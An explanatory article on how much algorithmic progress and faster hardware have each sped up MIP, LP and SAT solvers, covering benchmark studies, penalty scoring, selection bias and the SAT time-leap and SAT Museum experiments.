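The LP value is 0.5. Branching can continue forever, because there is always another branch, with x very large and y very negative or the reverse, where the LP value is still 0.5. Presolve can solve the problem immediately by dividing the constraint by 2 and rounding the limit of 0.5 down to 0, since a sum of integers is an integer. The speedup has no finite value when branching without this step never finishes.

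A supply-chain scheduling problem in the same slides shows the combined effect of these techniques. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, solved part of the problem in 3,466 seconds after examining 489,870 branches. CPLEX 11.0 added 215 cuts, examined 12 branches and solved the same part in 0.63 seconds. It was 5,500 times faster even though it spent about seven times as long on each branch. The planners had split the problem up because they could not at first find good plans for the whole of it. By the time of the slides, a solver could find the best plan for the whole problem in about 100 seconds.

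### What individual techniques contribute

Researchers measure the value of a single technique by switching it off and seeing how much slower the solver becomes. In a 2007 paper, Bixby and Rothberg disabled presolve at the start of the search, and the average running time rose about tenfold. Only disabling cutting planes hurt performance more. Huang and colleagues report that when Bixby and Rothberg removed one family of cuts at a time, performance suffered most without Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest family.

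Multiplying these factors does not give the total speedup, because the techniques interact. Some reductions make others possible, as when presolve removes one variable and can then remove more. Techniques can also overlap. If two families of cuts remove the same fractional solutions, switching off either may barely slow the solver, while switching off both slows it a great deal. Koch and colleagues therefore see no easy and meaningful way to divide the progress in MIP among its components. Researchers can compare whole versions more reliably, but the result still depends heavily on the models they choose.

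### How the choice of models changes the result

Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling, who both worked on CPLEX, compared its version 8.0 from 2002 with version 12.5 from 2012. Over 2,928 models, the geometric mean speedup was 4.71, or about 17% a year. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the old version timed out on 732 models and the new one on 87. If the old version had needed ten times the limit on each of those 732 models, the mean speedup would have been about 8.4.

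On models that were hard for version 8.0, the speedup reached 78.6. An earlier comparison of CPLEX 5.0 with 8.0 shows the same pattern, with a mean speedup of about 12 over all 758 models but 528 over those that took version 5.0 more than 27 hours. Hard models leave more room for improvement, but choosing them by the old program's running time also exaggerates the gain, because MIP running times depend partly on luck. A trivial change, such as reordering the constraints, can send the search down another path.

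Suppose two equally good programs each have an even chance of needing 10 or 1,000 seconds for any model. Of the models on which the old program took 1,000 seconds, the new program will take 1,000 seconds on half and 10 on the other half. If we test only those models, the new program's geometric mean speedup is √(1 × 100) = 10, although it is no better. Choosing models by the slower of the two running times avoids this bias, because it treats both programs alike.

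Developers also improve their solvers using the models they have. Koch and colleagues warned in 2010 that MIP programs tend to be tuned to models that people already know how to solve, since practitioners experiment with those. Hvattum and colleagues tested commercial solvers on 205 artificial problems that resemble SAT with an objective to maximize. On the groups of problems that every program could solve, CPLEX 12.1 was about 3.5 times faster than version 6.5. This is less than half of Lodi's 7.47, even though 12.1 is newer than the last version in Lodi's comparison. A rival solver, XPRESS, was no faster in version 20 than in version 12, though it found better solutions to the problems it could not finish. Because the old and new runs used different computers, the researchers had to adjust the times, so small differences mean little.

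Even a single company's figures for the same versions have changed. Bixby has published the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 three times:

| Year of publication | Speedup, Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.2 |
| 2015 | 12.8 |
| 2017 | 9.3 |

The tests must have changed between these dates, because the programs did not. One plausible explanation is that Gurobi's test library grew, and that the early versions had gained most on the models their developers already had.

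### New software on an old computer

Bixby extended his CPLEX chain with Gurobi's results. Public benchmarks in 2009 showed that Gurobi 1.0 was about as fast as CPLEX 11, and by 2015 Gurobi 6.5 was 38.6 times faster than Gurobi 1.0 in the company's tests. Multiplying the CPLEX chain's 29,530 by 38.6 gives 1.14 million, which Bixby describes as a machine-independent improvement of over 1.1 million times since 1991, or a factor of 1.8 a year.

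He then asks his audience whether they would rather solve a MIP with today's software on a 1991 computer or with 1991 software on today's computer. He says the new software on the old computer would be about 400 times faster.

This looks like a calculation and not a measurement. If software and hardware do not interact, the advantage of the new software on the old computer is the algorithmic factor divided by the hardware factor:

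T(old, new) / T(new, old) = A / H

An algorithmic factor of 1.14 million and a 400-fold advantage over hardware imply a hardware factor of 2,850. In 2017 Bixby raised the algorithmic factor to over 1.3 million but lowered the advantage to about 300, which implies a hardware factor of about 4,300.

The advantage disappears if Lodi's 67.9 replaces Bixby's 29,530. The algorithmic factor up to 2015 becomes 67.9 × 38.6 = 2,620, slightly less than the hardware factor of 2,850, so the old software on the new computer would be about 9% faster than the new software on the old computer. With the 2017 figures, it would be about 50% faster.

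Lodi's figure is too low for this purpose, however. Version 11.0 solved about 1,243 of the 1,852 models. If Lodi's 1,734 models belong to the same set, at least 491 of them defeated even the new version, and each of these counts as no progress. Over the models that version 11.0 did solve, the mean speedup must then be at least

67.9^(1,734/1,243) ≈ 360

With this figure, the new software on the old computer is faster than the old software on the new computer by a factor of about 5. Bixby's preference is therefore probably still right for models that a modern solver can handle, but the advantage reaches a factor of 400 only with the chained figure. The calculation also ignores differences in memory and in the number of cores. Researchers have since tested the equivalent choice for SAT on real computers.

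### The 450-billion-fold speedup

Dimitris Bertsimas and co-authors cite a far larger speedup for MIP solving, a factor of 450 billion between 1991 and 2015 from software and hardware combined. The software part can be reconstructed from Bixby's 2015 slides by multiplying the factor of 29,530 for CPLEX by the 27.6 for Gurobi up to version 6.0, which gives about 815,000. The remaining factor of about 550,000 must then come from hardware.

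That is almost 200 times the hardware factor of 2,850 behind Bixby's choice. The larger factor is plausible for the world's fastest supercomputers, which grew largely by adding processors, but a typical MIP solver runs on one computer and cannot use thousands of processors effectively. With a hardware factor of 2,850, the total speedup falls from 450 billion to 2.3 billion. Replacing the chained CPLEX figure with Lodi's lowers it further to about 5 million. The share of the speedup due to algorithms, measured on a log scale, varies much less. It is 51% in the original claim, 63% with the smaller hardware factor, and 49% with Lodi's figure as well.

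### Gains in recent releases

*Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (2025), a survey, reports that solvers can now find the best solution within seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade ago. Vendors' own tests give some idea of the pace, though they use private collections of models. According to Gurobi (2019), version 1.1 left 994 of its test models unsolved after 10,000 seconds, while version 8.0 left 83. Progress continued through version 7.0, which solved more than half of the models that version 6.0 could not.

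A single release can bring a much smaller gain than the typical release in Bixby's chain, which brought tens of percent or more. IBM (2020), which then developed CPLEX, compared versions 12.9 and 12.10 on 5,118 models. The new version took 5% less time on models that needed more than a second and 9% less on those that needed more than 100 seconds.

Hardware and software gains are also hard to separate in newer solvers that run on graphics processors (GPUs). In April 2026 the optimization-software company GAMS tested a new version of NVIDIA's solver cuOpt on a benchmark for finding good whole-number solutions. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) reports that the average score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.0651 to 0.0383, an improvement of 1.7 times. But the earlier version ran on an H100 GPU and the new one on the newer B200, and GAMS credits both the software and the chip. GAMS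 would have to run the new version on the H100 to separate their effects.

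## What did running the solvers of 2001 against those of 2020 show?

Between about 2001 and 2020, LP solving became about 180 times faster and MIP solving about 1,000 times faster. Faster computers account for a factor of 20 in each, and better programs for a factor of 9 in LP and 50 in MIP. Koch and colleagues obtained these figures by running old and new solvers on the same modern computer. The factor of 50 is based on less than a third of their MIP problems, because the old solvers could not finish the others within a day.

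### The experiment

Koch and colleagues compared two virtual best solvers, one old and one new, rather than successive versions of one program. A virtual best solver uses the result of whichever program in its set is fastest on each instance. For MIP, the old set is CPLEX 7.0 (2000) and Xpress 14.10 (2002), and the new set is CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020) and Xpress 8.11 (2020). For LP, both sets also include a version of MOSEK, and the new one adds COPT, a Chinese solver. All the programs ran with their default settings on a PC with an Intel i7-9700K processor. The new ones could use up to eight threads, so the algorithmic factor includes some gain from parallel hardware.

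Such a test can go back only about twenty years. The old 32-bit programs failed to run on one of the researchers' newer systems, and current programs do not run on 32-bit computers. Because the researchers could not run the new programs on the old computer, they measured the algorithmic factor on the new computer and estimated the hardware factor separately.

For the hardware estimate they found a working PC with an 870 MHz Pentium III processor. The barrier method of CPLEX 7.0 solved 33 LPs an average of 21 times faster on the i7 than on the Pentium, with factors from 16 to almost 47 on individual problems. They also tested CPLEX's network simplex code, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. This code seems not to have changed in twenty years, since versions 7.0 and 12.10 take exactly the same number of steps. In slides about the study, Koch and colleagues give the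 average times for 16 network problems:

| Program | Computer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 7.0 | Pentium III | 1,146 s |
| CPLEX 7.0 | i7, otherwise idle | 55.6 s |
| CPLEX 12.10 | i7, otherwise idle | 55.8 s |
| CPLEX 12.10 | i7, fully loaded | 121.1 s |

With no other tasks running, the i7 was 20.6 times faster than the Pentium. If it ran at its top speed of 4.7 GHz, the faster clock accounts for a factor of 5.4, and the remaining factor of 3.8 must come from faster memory and more work per clock cycle. When other tasks kept the whole processor busy, the hardware factor fell to 9.5, so the usual figure of 20 applies only to an otherwise idle computer.

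### The average speedups

| | LP | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved by both old and new | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Algorithmic factor | 9 | 50 |
| Hardware factor | 20 | 20 |
| Total speedup | 180 | 1,000 |
| Log share of algorithms | 42% | 57% |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 12% | 22% |
| Yearly gain from hardware | 16% | 16% |

With the hardware factor of 9.5 for a busy computer and the same algorithmic factors, algorithms would account for 49% of the speedup on a log scale for LP and 63% for MIP.

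In Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004, LP algorithms sped up by 66% a year and computers by 59%. Both rates dropped sharply after that, which is why algorithms' share of the LP speedup fell only from 52% to 42%. Koch and colleagues saw little theoretical progress in LP after 2001. Developers improved presolve, made better use of the zeros in large models and parallelized the barrier methods further. Individual methods within a solver often got no faster, but the fastest option in 2020 was faster than the fastest in 2001.

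Individual MIPs vary much more than LPs. For a few of them, the researchers also timed the old solver on the Pentium, which gives the total speedup directly:

| Instance | Old solver, Pentium III | New solver, i7 | Total speedup | Branches, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 | 131, 24 |
| mas76 | 198 s | 3.50 s | 57 | 467,454, 192,719 |
| air05 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 | 1,961, 2,189 |
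| bell5 | 411 s | 0.03 s | 13,700 | 687,056, 915 |
| neos-1171737 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 | 28,354, 1 |

Two decades of software development made almost no difference on nw04, which the old and new solvers both solved in about two seconds on the i7. The largest speedups occurred where cutting planes, presolve and heuristics made most of the search unnecessary. On neos-1171737, for example, the old solver searched for 32 hours, while the new one finished without branching. Among all 339 MIPs, the old solvers finished 2 without branching and the new ones 25.

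### Problems the old solvers could not finish

Koch and colleagues believe that these averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms. Their main evidence comes from the 240 instances in the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, a standard library of MIPs. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of them (62%) within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers needed a geometric mean of 104 seconds for the same 149. They solved 123 in less than ten minutes and all but two in less than an hour. All three new solvers solved 105 of the 149, so the result does not depend on one exceptional program.

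Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of 830, which is a lower bound for the 149 instances because the old solvers would have needed more than a day for each. The researchers call reporting this figure as the speedup misleading. It covers only instances on which the old solvers failed, and choosing instances by the old solvers' running time exaggerates the gain.

The choice of library also favours the new solvers. According to Koch and colleagues, an instance could enter the benchmark set only if at least one of the solvers considered could finish it within four hours. Those solvers dated from around 2017, so the 2020 versions were nearly guaranteed to succeed. A library built by the same rule in 2001 would have contained only instances that were solvable then. The 62% is good evidence that the range of solvable problems grew a great deal, but it does not measure the share of industrial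 problems that became solvable.

A solver's speed and the range of problems it can solve can also change separately. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports that version 9.0 of SCIP, a solver developed by academic researchers, solved 637 of 785 test instances, compared with 618 for version 8.0, while the average running time fell by only 1%. A study that looked only at average times would have found almost no progress.

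### Why faster computers barely extend the range

Koch and colleagues argue that a faster computer would not have helped the old solvers with many of the 149 instances. In their tests, only 14 instances took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours. Waiting 24 hours instead of 2 is equivalent to using a computer 12 times faster, which is about 17 years of hardware progress at 16% a year. That progress would have let the old solvers finish at most 14 more instances within two hours.

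The new solvers follow the same pattern. They had six hours per instance but solved only 2 of the 149 in the last five. If a MIP solver can solve a problem at all, it usually does so fairly soon.

Exponential growth explains why. If each extra whole-number variable doubles the number of branches, a computer that is 20 times faster can handle only about four more variables in the same time, since 2^4 = 16. A presolve step that fixes 20 variables would reduce the search by a factor of about a million.

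If we plot the solution times of all instances from easiest to hardest, the curve is low for those a solver can handle and then rises almost vertically. A faster computer lowers the whole curve but hardly moves the steep part, while a better algorithm can move the steep part to the right. In the researchers' experience, an instance usually becomes solvable because of a new algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce its solution time until it is easy, after which most of the gain comes from hardware.

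The study left out nine instances from MIPLIB 2003, an earlier edition of the library, because even the new solvers could not solve them within six hours. Koch and colleagues note that supercomputers have solved two of these, ds and stp3d. On a third, t1717, a parallel version of SCIP running on 103,680 processor cores found better solutions but could not prove that any was optimal.

Better formulations can also make a problem easier to solve, but the experiment holds these constant. One of the nine, mkc, became solvable after someone reformulated it. Another, dano3mip, involves designing a network of 24 nodes in which the busiest link carries as little traffic as possible. In a simple formulation, the first LP gives a lower bound of only 30 units on the busiest link's traffic, while in the library's formulation it gives 576. The best known solution is about 664, according to MIPLIB's change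 log, which lists no proof that it is optimal.

The argument about hardware does not extend to LP, because the old solvers could finish every LP in the test that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. Their main limit was memory, since a 32-bit program can use at most 4 GB. When researchers published an LP called zib03 in 2008, with 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, no program could solve it. The barrier method needed about 256 GB of memory, which few computers had. In 2009 Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX by keeping data on disk. The run took 139 days, with each step taking 56 hours. A later computer with 2 TB of memory and 88 cores needed 16.5 hours for the whole run. For LPs of this size, larger memories mattered at least as much as better algorithms.

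### How time limits and penalties change the speedup

A penalized average runtime (PAR) score averages a solver's runtimes, counting each timeout as a fixed multiple of the time limit. PAR1 counts a timeout as the limit itself, PAR10 as ten times the limit and PAR100 as a hundred times. If the old solver reaches a one-hour limit and the new one finishes in 36 seconds, the same two runs give a speedup of 100 under PAR1, 1,000 under PAR10 and 10,000 under PAR100.

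The penalty is meant to make a failure count as clearly worse than a run that finishes just in time. But Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) point out in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* that the size of the penalty is arbitrary, and that raising the time limit can improve a program's score. Under PAR10, a run that needs 150 seconds counts as 1,000 seconds if the limit is 100 seconds, but as 150 seconds if the limit is 200.

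Koch and colleagues calculated what their own MIPLIB 2017 runs would give under different rules. The last column below combines each result with the hardware factor of 20:

| Time limit | Timeout counted as | Algorithmic "speedup" | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 | 55% |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 226 | 64% |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 1,374 | 71% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 | 66% |
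| 24 hours | 240 hours | 1,647 | 71% |
| 24 hours | 2,400 hours | 8,125 | 75% |

The speedups differ by a factor of 220, and nearly all of this comes from the numbers that stand in for timeouts. Let s be the share of instances on which only the old solver times out. If the penalty multiplies each of those running times by k, the geometric mean speedup rises by a factor of

k^s

With the 24-hour limit, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the speedup by about 4.9, or 10^0.69. This implies that s, the share of instances that only the new solvers finished, is 69%. The share across all instances was slightly lower, at 62%, perhaps because the speedup calculation leaves out some very easy ones. The penalty therefore reflects only how often the old solvers failed and adds no information about speed.

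The same formula explains the effect of the time limit. If the old solvers fail on 69% of the instances with either limit, raising it from 1 hour to 24 should multiply the speedup by 24^0.69, or about 9. That would take the speedup from 37 to 333, close to the 335 in the table. The speedup grew mainly because runs that still had not finished were counted as 24 hours instead of 1.

The factor of 335 is nevertheless more meaningful than the penalized figures, which could be above or below the true speedup. The old solvers' true running times were at least as long as the times entered for them, so 335 is a lower bound on the average speedup for these instances. On a log scale, algorithms then account for at least 66% of the progress on this benchmark. Koch and colleagues prefer to report the factor of 50 on instances that both old and new solvers could solve separately from the 62% of instances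 that only the new solvers could. This avoids guessing how long the old solvers would have taken.

### Easy instances and default settings

Dropping easy instances tends to raise the average speedup, as it did in Bixby's test. Koch and colleagues dropped 19 MIPs that the old solvers finished in less than ten seconds and the new ones in less than one, because they could not time these accurately. They also rounded times below one second up to one second, which lowers the measured speedup. Some instances that took the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds now take less than one, so their recorded speedup cannot exceed 6,000.

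The effect of default settings is harder to judge. Developers have probably improved the defaults since 2001, so adjusting the settings by hand might have helped the old solvers more than the new ones, but the new solvers have more settings to adjust. The researchers did not try to find the best settings for each instance. If experts in 2001 could get much better results by hand, the factor of 50 overstates how much two decades of development helped them, though not how much it helped ordinary users.

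### Tuning to the benchmark

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that developers have tuned the new solvers to the MIPLIB instances, which may exaggerate the progress. Hans Mittelmann, who runs public solver benchmarks at Arizona State University, tested for such tuning by disguising the instances. In one version of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems, the order of the constraints and variables was random and a quick presolve had already simplified the models. The disguised problems are mathematically equivalent to the originals. Mittelmann (2024), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, gives the number that each solver finished within two hours:

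| Solver | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| TAYLR | 227 | 181 |
| OptVerse | 222 | 203 |
| COPT | 220 | 217 |
| XOPT | 188 | 160 |
| HiGHS | 159 | 151 |
| SCIP | 139 | 128 |

TAYLR fell from first place to third. Tuning is a likely reason, though Mittelmann raises it only as a possibility. SCIP also lost 11 instances, so the disguise may make some problems harder for any solver.

This table includes none of the three commercial MIP solvers from the 2001–2020 comparison, so we don't know how much they would have lost. But even if they had lost 46 instances, as TAYLR did, and all 46 were among the 149 that the old solvers could not finish, 103 newly solvable instances would remain.

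Checking these solvers has since become harder. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) reports that at a conference in 2018, Gurobi presented results on 99 of the 240 instances and wrongly attributed this selection to the public benchmark. On those instances, Gurobi was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. Gurobi apologized, but the owners of CPLEX and Xpress demanded that Mittelmann remove the results for their solvers. Gurobi withdrew from the benchmarks in August 2024 (Mittelmann, *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*). It said that many of the test sets were too small, and that checking for over-tuning, especially with machine learning, required more resources than the benchmark had. Anyone extending the comparison past 2020 must therefore run the commercial solvers themselves or rely on the vendors' figures.

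### Luck

Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, measured how much a MIP solver's running time varies by chance. They ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 MIPLIB instances, changing only the random seed and the order of constraints and variables. Running times were stable on many instances, but on one, most runs finished in well under a minute while 11 reached the four-hour limit. Another instance was still on MIPLIB's list of unsolved problems, and 2 of the 100 runs solved it, one in 123 seconds. The old solvers might likewise have solved some of the 149 instances they failed to finish if the constraints and variables had been in a different order.

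Koch and colleagues checked whether the old solvers were more erratic than the new ones. They created ten random reorderings of each instance that both could solve and counted the branches. The standard deviation of the count, divided by the mean, averaged 0.14 for the old virtual best solver. For the new one, it averaged 0.07 on a single thread and 0.11 on eight. New solvers are therefore somewhat more predictable, at least on problems the old ones could solve.

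Chance also gives the new virtual best solver an advantage that the researchers do not discuss. For each MIP, it takes the best of six runs, from three solvers with one and eight threads each, while the old one takes the better of two. Suppose that every run independently has an even chance of taking 10 or 1,000 seconds. The geometric mean is then 32 seconds for the best of two runs and 11 seconds for the best of six, so the new virtual best solver looks three times faster although no program has improved. The real effect is probably smaller, because most instances vary much less than this and runs of the same solver are not independent. Even if it were a factor of three, the algorithmic factor for MIP would still be about 17, and algorithms would account for 49% of the speedup on a log scale.

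## Does a new SAT solver on an old computer beat an old solver on a new one?

Yes, but only slightly on average. Fichte and colleagues ran both combinations on real computers built twenty years apart. New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 46.8% of the test problems, while old solvers on the new computer solved 40.0%. The two combinations tie at 124 out of 200 problems if a problem counts as solved when at least one solver in the group finished it.

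### The time leap test

Bixby calculated how today's software on a 1991 computer would compare with 1991 software on today's computer. A similar thought experiment about MIP, by Sebastian Stiller, gave Fichte and colleagues the idea of running a real test with SAT solvers. Their "time leap challenge" was a contest between two teams. One team ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. The other ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server with 3 GHz Intel Xeon processors.

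They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one, so they tested all four combinations of solver and computer. Koch and colleagues could not do this for MIP. It was possible for SAT because the three new solvers still compiled on 32-bit systems and the standard format for SAT problems dates from 1993.

Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of the 200 problems. The table gives the number it solved:

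| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | | **26.3%** | **40.0%** |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | | **46.8%** | **95.5%** |

Comparisons between individual solvers favour the new software. The best new solver on the old computer solved 106 problems, and the best old solver on the new computer solved 93. If we compare each new solver on the old computer with each old solver on the new one, the new solver wins eight of the nine pairings. (The paper reports seven, but MapleSat19 beats both zChaff and Grasp.) In the ninth, siege beats MapleSat19, which was the strongest solver on the new computer but did badly on the old one.

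The tie at 124 is between two virtual best solvers, each of which counts a problem as solved if any of its three solvers solved it. On the old computer, Glucose solved 106 problems and the other two new solvers added 18. On the new computer, siege solved 93 and the other two old solvers added 31. The old solvers therefore caught up by solving different problems from one another.

### Why the order of comparison matters

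The new computer added 14 percentage points to the old solvers' average and 49 to the new solvers' average. The new solvers added 21 points on the old computer and 56 on the new one. Upgrading both added 69 points. Software accounts for 80% of that gain if we upgrade the computer first, but 30% if we upgrade the software first.

The result is similar for the virtual best solvers. Upgrading either the hardware or the solvers alone raised the number of instances solved from 87 to 124. Adding the other upgrade raised it to 198, so whichever upgrade is counted second accounts for two thirds of the total gain.

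This looks like a strong interaction between hardware and software, but counts can produce the same pattern without any interaction. Suppose a new computer and a new solver each make every run exactly ten times faster, and the time limit is 900 seconds:

| | No upgrade | One upgrade | Both upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 500 s | 50 s | 5 s |
| Problem 2 | 5,000 s | 500 s | 50 s |
| Problem 3 | 50,000 s | 5,000 s | 500 s |
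| Problem 4 | 80,000 s | 8,000 s | 800 s |
| **Solved within the limit** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The first upgrade adds one solved problem and the second adds two, although each is a tenfold speedup. The number an upgrade adds depends on how many problems the solver was previously just too slow to solve. For the same reason, the rise from 40.0% to 95.5% doesn't mean that new solvers are 2.4 times faster, and they could be ten or ten thousand times faster.

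If the two upgrades tie, algorithms account for half of the speedup on a log scale, averaged over the two possible orders of upgrading. Suppose a problem takes the old solver 1,000 seconds on the old computer, either upgrade alone reduces this to 50 seconds, and both together reduce it to 1 second. The first upgrade gives a factor of 20 and the second a factor of 50, whichever comes first. The log share of algorithms is therefore 57% if the computer is upgraded first and 43% if the solver is, which averages to 50%. Equal counts do not imply equal running times, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that hardware and algorithms contributed about equally. The individual solvers' results suggest that algorithms contributed slightly more.

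### How the set-up affected the result

Fichte and colleagues limited both computers to 512 MB of memory because Intel machines from around 2002 rarely had more. The new server could therefore use almost none of its 128 GB. Raising the limit to 1 GB made very little difference to the solvers they tried, but they had already excluded the problems from the 2002 to 2019 competitions, partly because some of the newer ones were too large for the old computer. They also used only sequential solvers, which left all but one of the server's cores idle. These choices made the new computer look less useful than it would be in practice.

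The choice of problems probably favoured the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues first tried several collections with Glucose, one of the new solvers, on modern hardware. They rejected one collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved almost all of it in less than a second per problem. In the collection they chose, Glucose solved 189 of the 200 problems in an average of 86 seconds. A collection that suits Glucose is likely to suit other solvers from the same period, so the 95.5% for new solvers on the new computer partly reflects this selection. The problems also came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, years after the old solvers were developed. However, the researchers made sure that old solvers could still solve plenty of them on modern hardware.

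The result is even more sensitive to the choice of old solvers. Fichte and colleagues also ran some solvers that were on neither team. On the new computer, satz (1998) solved 9 problems, SATO (2000) solved 19, and the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 178, compared with 106 for Glucose on the old computer. Algorithms would have won overwhelmingly if the old team had consisted of solvers like satz, but hardware would have won with solvers like MiniSat. The contest is close only for old solvers from the first years of clause learning.

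A more serious objection is that some of the old solvers' answers were wrong. Fichte and colleagues state that they did not check the answers. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call the experiment "bogus", partly for this reason. On one problem, zChaff reported within 0.1 seconds, without trying a single value, that the formula was satisfiable. Grasp gave the same answer, but all the other solvers found the formula unsatisfiable. Biere and colleagues found nine such contradictions in the results from the new computer, not counting problems that only zChaff reported solving. If the old solvers lost one problem for each contradiction, their virtual best solver would drop from 124 to 115. The new solvers on the old computer would then win by every measure in the paper. Biere and colleagues say that the correction makes the new solvers look much better than they did in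 the published result.

Biere wrote CaDiCaL, one of the new solvers, so he is not a neutral critic, but anyone can check whether an assignment satisfies a formula. The corrected result probably favors algorithms by a modest margin.

### How fast solvers improve on the same hardware

A simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold the hardware constant and compare solvers from different years. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace analysed the SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011. The time per problem fell by 19% a year for both industrial problems and handcrafted ones, which people construct to be difficult. Solvers therefore became about 23% faster each year (1/0.81 ≈ 1.23), or 2.3 times faster over the four years. Koch and colleagues later found almost the same rate, 22% a year, for MIP algorithms.

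Solvers improved faster on hard problems than on easy ones, as they did in MIP. Some of this difference may again be a selection effect. Four years is also a short period for a field that progresses unevenly.

The SAT Museum covers a much longer period. Biere and colleagues collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, and ran them all on the same type of 2016 computer. Each solver had up to 5,000 seconds for each of 2,000 problems, which came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Some of the old code no longer compiled, and some gave wrong answers because it had fixed limits on formula size or was written for 32-bit computers. The researchers repaired these faults, and in the final runs no two solvers gave contradictory answers.

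Newer solvers generally solved more problems than older ones on all six sets. The researchers describe progress in most years as rather slow, with a jump every three to five years. One of the two largest jumps came in the mid-2000s with preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search starts. In 2005, MiniSat combined with a preprocessor called SatELite won the competition by a wide margin.

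SatELite's main technique is to eliminate variables. The dress code from earlier has three clauses:

- no tie, or a shirt
- a tie or a shirt
- no tie, or no shirt

To eliminate the variable "tie", the preprocessor combines each clause that contains "a tie" with each clause that contains "no tie", leaves out both tie terms, and replaces the original clauses with the results. The first and second clauses give "a shirt or a shirt", which is just "a shirt". The second and third give "a shirt or no shirt", which is always true, so the preprocessor removes it. Three clauses with two variables become one clause with one variable, and the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was. Elimination can also produce more clauses than it removes, so solvers eliminate a variable only if the formula does not grow too much.

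The other large jump came between 2016 and 2020, though its date depends on the set of problems. Biere and colleagues attribute it to three changes:

- more aggressive elimination of variables
- local search, which starts with a value for every variable and changes them one at a time to satisfy more clauses
- rephasing, which regularly resets the value that the solver tries first for each variable

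Developers tune their solvers on problems from earlier competitions, which could make recent solvers look better than they are. The 2022 winner was a modified version of the 2021 winner, and its developers had access to the 2021 problems. It came first on those problems, but the 2021 winner did slightly better in the Museum's runs on the 2022 problems, which were new to both. Tuning can therefore explain small differences between consecutive winners. It doesn't explain the larger trend well, because recent solvers also beat old ones on the problems from 2002 and 2011, and developers probably didn't tune a 2022 solver for 2002 problems.

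The Museum's results cannot be turned into a log share because Biere and colleagues plotted how many problems each solver finished within a given time and did not calculate an average speedup.

### Has SAT solving had a major advance in two decades?

Biere and colleagues built the Museum partly to answer the claim that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough in nearly twenty years. Two of the field's pioneers, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who created Grasp in the 1990s, have both argued this, Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and Sakallah in a 2023 seminar.

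Some experimental evidence supports their side. Many applications call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas, which is known as incremental solving. Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on incremental problems from MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The recent winners did better than MiniSat on only two families of problems. If that is typical, much of the progress in the competitions has not reached people who use solvers inside larger programs.

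The time leap results offer some support too. On the 2019 computer, the number of problems solved rose by 85 in five years, from 93 for siege (2003) to 178 for MiniSat (2008), but by only 17 in the next eleven, to 195 for MapleSat19 (2019). However, MiniSat left only 22 problems unsolved, so this collection could not have shown a large advance after 2008.

Biere and colleagues reply that recent solvers win consistently on six sets of problems from two decades. Another researcher, Laurent Simon, had suggested that recent competitions select problems in a way that favours new solvers, and that the 2011 problems might not show the same trend. The Museum's runs show the same progress on the 2011 problems as on the other sets. Biere and colleagues also cite other work on incremental solving, in which CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin at finding variables that have the same value in every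 satisfying assignment.

The Museum's creators acknowledge that they have a stake in the answer, since all of them have entered or organized the competitions. Even so, their runs show that general-purpose solvers kept improving on competition problems. It could still be true that no single advance since about 2001 has mattered as much as clause learning. That would fit both the Museum's description of slow progress with occasional jumps and the 2023 survey by Fichte and colleagues, which describes a breakthrough around 2000 followed by continuous advances.

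The disagreement matters because algorithms' share of the speedup depends on the starting year. A comparison that starts with satz in 1998 includes the arrival of fast clause-learning solvers, which a comparison that starts with MiniSat in 2008 leaves out. Computers improved throughout both periods.

### Recent competitions

Since 2020, most of the winners have been versions of Kissat, a solver from Biere's group. In 2024 a new version of Kissat won the main track overall and for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. The runners-up included solvers derived from earlier versions of Kissat.

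*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top three solvers solved 327, 321 and 317 of 400 problems. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, led because it solved 173 satisfiable formulas to the runner-up's 163. It was not among the top three on unsatisfiable formulas. The competition ranks solvers by PAR2, the average running time with each timeout counted as twice the time limit, and the winner's score was 7% lower than the runner-up's. Gaps between winners and runners-up are often small because many solvers share code.

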